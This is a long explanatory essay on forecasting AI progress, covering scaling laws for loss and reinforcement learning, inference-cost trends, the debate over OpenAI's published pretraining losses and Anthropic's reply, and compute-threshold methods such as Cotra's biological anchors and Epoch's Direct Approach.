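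The constants also depend on how the models were trained. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that theirs depended on the vocabulary and how they split text into tokens, and had no fundamental meaning. Better data can change the best ratio of text to parameters, and a new architecture needs a new fit. Even a clean trend on one mix of data is an average, which can hide large differences between kinds of text, so Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track each kind separately in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

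Commercial models often lie outside the range of the fit for another reason. The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a training budget, but a company also pays to run the model for its customers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore often train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that laws fitted only to compute-optimal runs predict the loss of such models less well. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan's formula explained 50%.

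### Reinforcement learning has a different curve

All of these laws describe pretraining, which still matters. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses OpenAI measurements that show loss still falling in the company's latest models, though by date rather than by compute. But developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which has no next-word loss to extrapolate. Researchers instead measure how often the model solves a problem, and that rate can't exceed 100%.

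Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find the shape of this curve. They fitted an S-curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (M − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>k</sup>)

Here R is the success rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, R<sub>0</sub> is the rate before that training, and M is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, a model trained with ten times C<sub>mid</sub> achieves 91% of the possible gain, and the next tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 percentage points to that share.

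In their largest test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its success on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time, and the model's results followed it closely up to 100,000 hours. This is good evidence for the method, but the test extends the curve only twofold, while forecasters often extend pretraining curves a hundredfold or more.

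The ceiling can also move. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues did the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a much larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models with lower pretraining loss do better after reinforcement learning. A ceiling therefore applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general.

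Some tasks probably don't have a predictable curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing programs in two video games. The average game score did not extrapolate well. The researchers then gave the programs chess-style ratings by comparing their scores on the same game levels. These ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, by 224 to 241 points for each tenfold increase, and the trend held for up to 100 times more compute. On the standard chess scale, a program with that advantage would win nearly four in five games against one with a tenth of the compute. But in one of the games the best model size sometimes shrank as compute grew, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws will not exist for every environment.

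Compute for reinforcement learning could at first grow much faster than total training compute because it started so small. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. From that point, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached it.

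### Compute spent while answering

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for the compute this reasoning uses every time someone runs the model. If recent progress came mostly from longer reasoning, it may slow when companies can no longer afford to extend the reasoning further.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) tried to separate the gains due to reinforcement learning from those due to longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built on. On a set of hard mathematics problems, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points when both models wrote answers of the same length. Letting the reasoning model write up to 30 times as much added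 another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On two other tests, longer answers accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. These figures describe the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, and the results for later generations could differ.

Ord also argued that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute. In charts that OpenAI published for o1, using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which implies that matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times more compute.

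Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer answers account for much of the gain but gives reasons to distrust the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the data points were few, and methods have improved since. The best method Khatri and colleagues tested had more than twice the slope of a common earlier method. Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27%. Eight months later GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

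Existing AI abilities get cheaper over time, but each new ability may still cost more than the last when it first appears. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), examined this with a chart from METR, an organisation that measures time horizons. At their most efficient, the models on the chart cost between $0.40 and $40 for work that takes a human an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But on the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost $350 per hour of human work. Ord concluded that rising spending was driving part of the growth in time horizons, but warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates.

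Higher spending on inference may simply reflect larger tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) argues for tracking the cost of AI as a share of what a human would charge for the same task. If an AI takes on tasks twice as long at twice the cost, that share stays the same and progress can continue. Greenblatt used invented numbers, but METR's records of individual runs support the argument. Near the limit of their time horizons, recent models completed tasks for about 3% of the human cost, and the share did not rise from one model to the next. Time horizons doubled about every three months even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

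Ord's estimates were much higher because they used the budget allowed for each task, which has to cover the most expensive runs. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of only $1.29. Counting only successes favours cheap tasks, so 3% is probably too low for typical work. Still, the trend makes it hard to believe that unsustainable spending has driven most of the recent growth in time horizons.

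If the 3% figure is roughly right, companies could spend about 30 times more on each answer before AI became as expensive as human labour. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more compute per answer to perform as well. At that rate, a 30-fold increase would be equivalent to about 11 times more training compute, or a year and a half of growth at fivefold a year. This would be a one-time gain, and it could be smaller because MIRI also finds that each model stops improving once its answers reach a certain length.

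## From prediction error to what a model can do

The published Chinchilla formula predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute will cut the loss from 1.94 to 1.86. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the larger model will be able to fix a faulty program or plan an experiment. To predict that, a forecaster needs a second curve relating loss to scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models.

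That curve is hard to draw because loss is an average over every token in a text. A model that has learned to spell more place names may have the same loss as one that has learned to follow a mathematical argument. Most tokens are easy to predict, but an ability people care about can depend on predicting a few hard ones, such as those in the key step of a proof.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

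In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which language models scored near chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. They called these abilities emergent, and forecasters could not predict them from the scores of smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer and that a model has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others. If the marker gives credit only for a perfect answer, the chance of credit is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power:

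| Chance of getting one digit right | Loss per digit | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 percentage points to the all-or-nothing score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. On a test of 100 sums, the models in the first two rows would probably both score zero, and a researcher might conclude that neither was learning arithmetic. Marking each digit separately would have shown steady progress.

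This explains why a smooth improvement can look like a jump, but it only partly solves the forecaster's problem. Many of the results people want from AI really are all-or-nothing. For example, a program with one wrong line in ten usually doesn't run. To predict such an ability, a forecaster has to know which partial score to watch and how many steps the task requires.

Better scoring hasn't removed every jump either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" under other scoring methods. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size, on English and Chinese benchmarks, and still found abilities that appeared only once loss fell below some threshold. They concluded that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict everything a model with lower loss will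 be able to do.

### How often task scores follow a curve

If jumps were rare, a forecaster could treat them as exceptions. Lourie, Hu and Cho tried to find out how common they are by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study of models trained on several collections of text. In the favourable case, a task score y follows a simple formula:

y = a × e<sup>cx</sup> + b

Here x is the loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted to small models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close to this pattern. On the others, scores jumped, went up and down, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or fell as models improved.

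Some of these failures probably reflect the experiments more than the tasks. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and the trend changed completely on some of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in the first study but improved smoothly in the second, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho therefore call scaling laws for tasks unreliable under current practice, but say better techniques may fix this.

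Researchers at Apple got much better results later the same year by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 runs, with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted their scores on twelve benchmarks directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A / C<sup>α</sup>

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 4% and each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. The score then rises to 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%. These scores follow an S-curve, which starts slowly and looks like a sudden take-off to someone who sees only the first few points.

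The team fitted the constants to smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The direct formula was also more accurate than the usual two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then scores from loss, because errors in the first stage carry over into the second.

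This success has two limits for long-range forecasting. The team left out runs that scored within five points of chance, so the method works only after an ability has begun to show. A 6.7-fold increase is also little more than a year of growth at the current rate of fivefold a year. OpenAI has reported a longer extrapolation. Before it finished GPT-4, it predicted the model's average results on a set of short programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute. The average was predictable, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

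Averages are generally easier to forecast than single tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes and several methods of stretching a limited supply of text. The models' average accuracy on five benchmarks falls on a single curve when plotted against loss. This is compatible with the 39% figure because irregularities in different tasks can cancel out. On three harder benchmarks, where small models got almost nothing right, the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answer. This probability also followed the curve, but it is another measure of prediction and doesn't show how often a model would solve the problem.

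On a multiple-choice test, a model's loss can improve while its score falls. Loss depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer, while the score depends on whether that probability is higher than for any wrong answer. If the right answer goes from 30% to 40% while a wrong one goes from 25% to 45%, the model's loss on the question improves but its score drops from one to zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2025 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that this kind of scoring is one reason task performance has remained hard to predict. Task performance curves also vary so much in shape that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how each curve will continue.

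All of these comparisons work best when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, design and the way they split text into tokens. When the data differ, even the ranking of models can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on a test of conversational question answering. RedPajama appeared to be the better training data for the test when they measured loss on web text, but C4 appeared better when they measured it on program code.

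Laboratories change their training data from one model to the next, which weakens the link between loss and ability for the models that forecasters most want to predict.

### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless wants the industry to treat loss as a central measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he argues that modern AI only looks like a collection of separate techniques. He thinks most of them harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of text.

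Compression and prediction are effectively the same task. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a coding scheme based on the model can store that token in about log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. A loss of 0.90 nats per token therefore corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token. Once a model has learned common words and phrases, it can compress the text further only by finding deeper regularities, such as what a program is supposed to do. On this view, loss measures how well a model has learned the regularities that developers later turn into useful abilities.

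Loss also stays informative longer than benchmarks, which stop being useful once models get nearly every question right. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills improved as loss fell. Raschka also finds it striking how closely loss still tracks the performance that users notice.

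Pachocki backed the argument with data that companies usually keep secret. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining and before later training, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.904 for GPT-4o and about 0.876 for the larger GPT-4.5. These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which comes from different text split into different tokens.

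He had a policy in mind as well as a measurement. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged:

- Laboratories' losses are hard to compare.
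- A loss figure is detached from the evaluations on which a company could act.
- Loss takes no account of advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the unknown floor matters little for policy, because they want AI development to slow down now. But for a forecast, the floor matters as much here as it does in the Chinchilla formula.

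### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses by release date, leaving out one unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

For a model with a loss of 0.90, the typical probability it assigns to the correct next token is 40.7%. A year of progress at the old rate would raise it to 41.6%, and a year at the new rate to 47.5%.

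*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. Loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as the older GPT-4.5, so the first part of this improvement only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached.

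Forecasts should now depend on why loss began to fall faster. If AI has started to speed up pretraining research, the new rate could continue or increase. Mowshowitz takes the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

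A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog of research and computing power. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that this should be the default explanation until there is evidence against it. Around March 2026, close to the break, OpenAI trained a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved this, it could apply two years of ordinary human research to a single model, then use its accumulated computing power for several larger runs in quick succession.

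gw guesses from labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That would put five or six months between Spud and its successor, enough time for a major training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this happened, but criticises METR for leaving the possibility out of the analysis.

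Measurement problems could account for part of the break. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its set of held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer method uses a larger vocabulary, so its tokens are longer on average and each is harder to predict. Without a correction, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would look smaller than it was, and the earlier trend would look too flat. That could exaggerate a break in 2026, though the change came too early to produce one.

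The backlog seems the most likely of these explanations for at least a large part of the break, because it accounts for the flat years as well as the fall. It also leads to a much more modest projection, because if the fall made up for lost time, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. METR's two slopes imply an average of roughly 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. But a backlog of human research and a growing contribution from AI could both have helped cause the break, and a few months of data can't separate their effects.

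Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the recent models lie on the curve that fits the older ones, OpenAI simply trained bigger models. If they lie well below it, OpenAI found better methods or data, and the next question would be how much of that work AI did.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied two weeks after Pachocki's article with its own loss curve and an accompanying post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection was that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

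Three of Anthropic's models illustrate the point. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The Japanese news site oaoage gives these scores in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), together with Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
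|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 came third, 12 points behind o3, although a ranking by loss would have put it first. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, raised the score from 127 to 149 with virtually no change in loss.

The table also suggests that loss predicts ability reasonably well while the later training stays the same, though the evidence is a single comparison between models that differed in other ways. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI would have needed about 15 months of progress in pretraining to lower its loss that much. By comparison, the move to reasoning models went with a gain of 22 points.

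However, training after pretraining has greatly changed what models can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that even the older techniques for making models follow instructions can shift task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's graph that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

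In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the best ECI scores started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models drove that acceleration while their loss hardly changed. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was then getting the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier, although many people credited AI coding assistants. A forecaster who watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration.

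Companies could also manipulate loss if they had a reason to make it look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Whenever a Z came next in the test text, the model would give it a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's average loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but there may be subtler tricks. Honest changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or splitting text in a new way, can be just as confusing. oaoage reports that Kaplan raised a similar concern about training choices and the format of the test. Because each company measures loss on its own code, Kaplan recommends comparing only how fast their losses fall.

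### What a forecaster can do with a loss

A forecast of loss is most useful for comparing models that one developer trained on similar data and put through similar later training. Among such models, lower loss usually means better average performance, and a forecaster can use earlier models to estimate the size of the gain. Each change in data or later training requires a new estimate, which the forecaster can make only after seeing models trained in the new way.

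Predicting when a particular ability will appear is much harder. After OpenAI released its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster would need to know this to turn a projected loss into a date for, say, an AI that can do a researcher's job. Once a model has an ability, researchers can find the loss at which it appeared, as Du and colleagues did, but they can't measure this for abilities that no model has yet.

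The required loss may not be fixed, because better reinforcement learning can get more out of the same pretrained model, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of loss would be little help in predicting when that will happen.

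## How much compute would be enough: setting the threshold

No trend in loss or benchmark scores marks the point at which a model becomes an AGI. Forecasters therefore treat the compute threshold as an unknown quantity, give it a probability distribution, and compare it with the effective compute they expect developers to have:

P(AGI by year t) = P(R ≤ C<sub>t</sub>)

R is the effective compute required to train an AGI, and C<sub>t</sub> is the most that any developer can put into a training run by year t. The chance of AGI by year t is the chance that R is no greater than C<sub>t</sub>. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would be enough, and expects developers to reach 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in 2031, then the chance of AGI by 2031 is 30%. This formula leaves out any delay between having enough compute and building the AGI.

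### A worked example

Estimates of R vary so widely that forecasters work with its exponent. Suppose that log<sub>10</sub> R has a normal distribution with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 3. Then 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP is as likely to be too little as too much, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the requirement lies between 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>34</sup>. Suppose also that developers have 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of effective compute in 2026. The chance of AGI by 2030 then depends on how fast effective compute grows:

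| Growth in effective compute | Available in 2030 | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Chance, given that 10<sup>27</sup> was not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year | 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | 25% | 18% |
| One order of magnitude (tenfold) a year | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 50% | 45% |

With the slower growth, compute in 2030 is still two-thirds of a standard deviation below the mean, and a normal distribution has 25% of its probability below that point. With the faster growth, compute reaches the mean, so the chance is 50%.

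Developers already have 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and have not built an AGI, so the last column adjusts for this. The original distribution gave a 9% chance that this much would be enough. The adjustment removes that 9% and scales up the rest, so 25% becomes (25 − 9) / (100 − 9), or about 18%. This assumes that developers with enough compute would soon work out how to use it. If that can take years, part of the 9% should stay.

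The choice of mean matters as much as the growth rate. With a mean of 34 instead of 31, the 45% falls to 15%. Forecasters have tried to justify a particular mean mainly from biology or from scaling laws.

### Cotra's six anchors

The best-known attempt to set this threshold is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, and the target is a single model that would be transformative if developers ran many copies of it. Cotra used six "anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate how much compute such a model would need with 2020 methods.

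The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It multiplies Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, by the time a person takes to reach peak productivity, about a billion seconds (32 years), which gives 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low because AI models learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading. She therefore multiplied the figure by 1,000.

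The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any time, and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. Over roughly 600 million years, or 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, this comes to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. The total excludes the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment.

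Three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from the brain's speed and use the behaviour of existing AI models to work out the cost of training:

1. **Speed.** Cotra multiplied the brain's speed by ten, because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The model therefore uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to process what a person would take in during one second.
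2. **Size.** In existing networks, she reckoned, each parameter would account for roughly 30 FLOP per subjective second. That implies a model with about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. **Data.** She assumed that the number of training examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10<sup>13</sup> examples.
4. **Horizon.** Each example lasts H subjective seconds, the amount of experience the model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback.

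Multiplying these gives a training requirement of 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> × H, or H × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Rohin Shah set out this arithmetic in a summary posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). He noted that her results centre on a figure about ten times higher, probably because she multiplied whole distributions while he multiplied medians.

The data step soon became outdated. Cotra based the exponent of 0.8 partly on Kaplan's scaling laws, but Chinchilla later implied an exponent of 1. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would need about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, several hundred times as many examples as Cotra assumed.

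The horizon is even less certain. When a model predicts text, each guess can be checked against the next word immediately, but when a model runs a company, it might take years to tell whether a decision was good. Cotra divided the possibilities into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years).

Cotra's case for long horizons rests on how quickly people learn. A professional player of the video game Dota trains for a few years, while OpenAI's Dota program trained for the equivalent of 7,000. She expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution probably developed that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training a model to have it may require examples of similar length.

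There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can judge each step of a long task as the model takes it, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. The Dota program won games lasting about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

Most real training would mix short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one simple model, developers devote a fixed share of the data to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on. A share of 80% gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while a share of 20% gives 4.4 years. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

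The last anchor is the human genome. It holds about 750 megabytes of information, so the model is given 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> parameters, but it is still assumed to compute as fast as the brain. A model with so few parameters needs far fewer examples, though Cotra assumed that each would last between one and 32 years. She was sceptical of this anchor because, if it were right, about $2 million should have been enough to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person, and nobody had trained one.

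### Combining the anchors

Cotra gave each anchor a weight, which is her probability that it describes the smallest amount of compute that would work:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
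| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

She set the weights by judgement. She put an 80% chance on the compute in the long-horizon anchor, her cautious default, being enough. For the evolution anchor, she put the chance at 90%. One reason was that DeepMind's AlphaStar had learned to play the video game StarCraft with less computation than evolution performed in a second, yet was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

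Like the worked example, the report rules out amounts of compute that developers had already tried, but it does so gradually. Cotra ruled out anything below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the compute used for AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts from there up to 10<sup>27</sup>, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and she argued that if a somewhat larger run could have transformed the economy, some company would already have paid for it. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup>.

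The other side of the formula, the compute available each year, took up much less of the report. Cotra assumed that:

- spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP
- the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years
- better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years.

Together, these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year until the limits start to slow it, but physical compute alone has grown about fivefold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would take about 18 years to grow from the short-horizon median to the long-horizon median.

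In the resulting forecast, the median date by which a developer could afford to train a transformative model is 2052. Epoch AI gives the probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability can't exceed 90% this century because Cotra assumed that nobody would build transformative AI before 2100 if none of the anchors was enough.

Transformative AI could come later than this if developers lack suitable training data, or earlier if they find a cheaper route than training one enormous model. Cotra guessed that such considerations roughly cancel out and rounded her median to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could choose inputs that put the median anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

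### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wanted a threshold that did not depend on the brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), they ask how low a model's loss must be before an expert can't tell its work from a person's. They call this the Direct Approach. Like the Turing test, it assumes that a machine is competent if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a competent human's.

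The excess of a model's loss over the floor in the Chinchilla formula, d = L − E, measures how far its predictions are from the real pattern of human text. It is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to work out whether a model wrote the text. The judge starts at even odds, updates them after every token, and stops at a chosen level of confidence. For 90% confidence, the average number of tokens needed is

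k ≈ 1.76 × s / d

The slowdown factor s accounts for human judges missing most of the evidence, and it equals 1 for an ideal judge. Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.25, so an ideal judge could tell its text from human writing after about seven tokens. A person with a slowdown of 50 would need about 360 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

Barnett and Besiroglu considered automated science the most likely way for software to be transformative, so they set the required k at around the length of a scientific paper. Their 15th-to-85th-percentile ranges were about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for k and 10 to 290 for s. Values near the middle, 20,000 tokens for k and 50 for s, require an excess loss of 0.0044, less than a fiftieth of Chinchilla's. Reaching that loss takes about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP with the published Chinchilla constants, but about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> with the corrected constants of Besiroglu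 and colleagues. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* finds that the correction shortens the model's timelines.

The compute requirement is extremely sensitive to both inputs because excess loss falls slowly with compute. Under the published constants, cutting excess loss to a tenth takes about 3 million times more compute. If a forecaster overestimates the slowdown by a factor of ten, the requirement comes out about 3 million times too low. Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that could measure the slowdown, but they had to guess its value for their forecast. If the two inputs are independent, their ranges imply a middle 70% interval for the requirement that spans about 14 orders of magnitude.

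The Direct Approach is meant to give an upper bound on the compute required. A model that nobody can distinguish from a human expert must be at least as good as one, but a model can be competent without passing for human. The best Go programs, for example, play better than people and in a recognisably different way. AI might also find better ways to do science than imitating scientists, or it might transform the world by some route other than science. In any of these cases, developers would need less compute than the bound implies.

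The bound is soft because it requires the Chinchilla law to hold over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested, and to apply to scientific writing as well as ordinary web text. Also, a judge who only reads a paper may not notice that the model invented the experiments, so a model could pass the test without being able to do research. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for a judge with unlimited time and tools, who could check the results. But such a judge would have a much smaller slowdown, and reducing the slowdown from 50 to 1 multiplies the compute requirement by about 100 billion.

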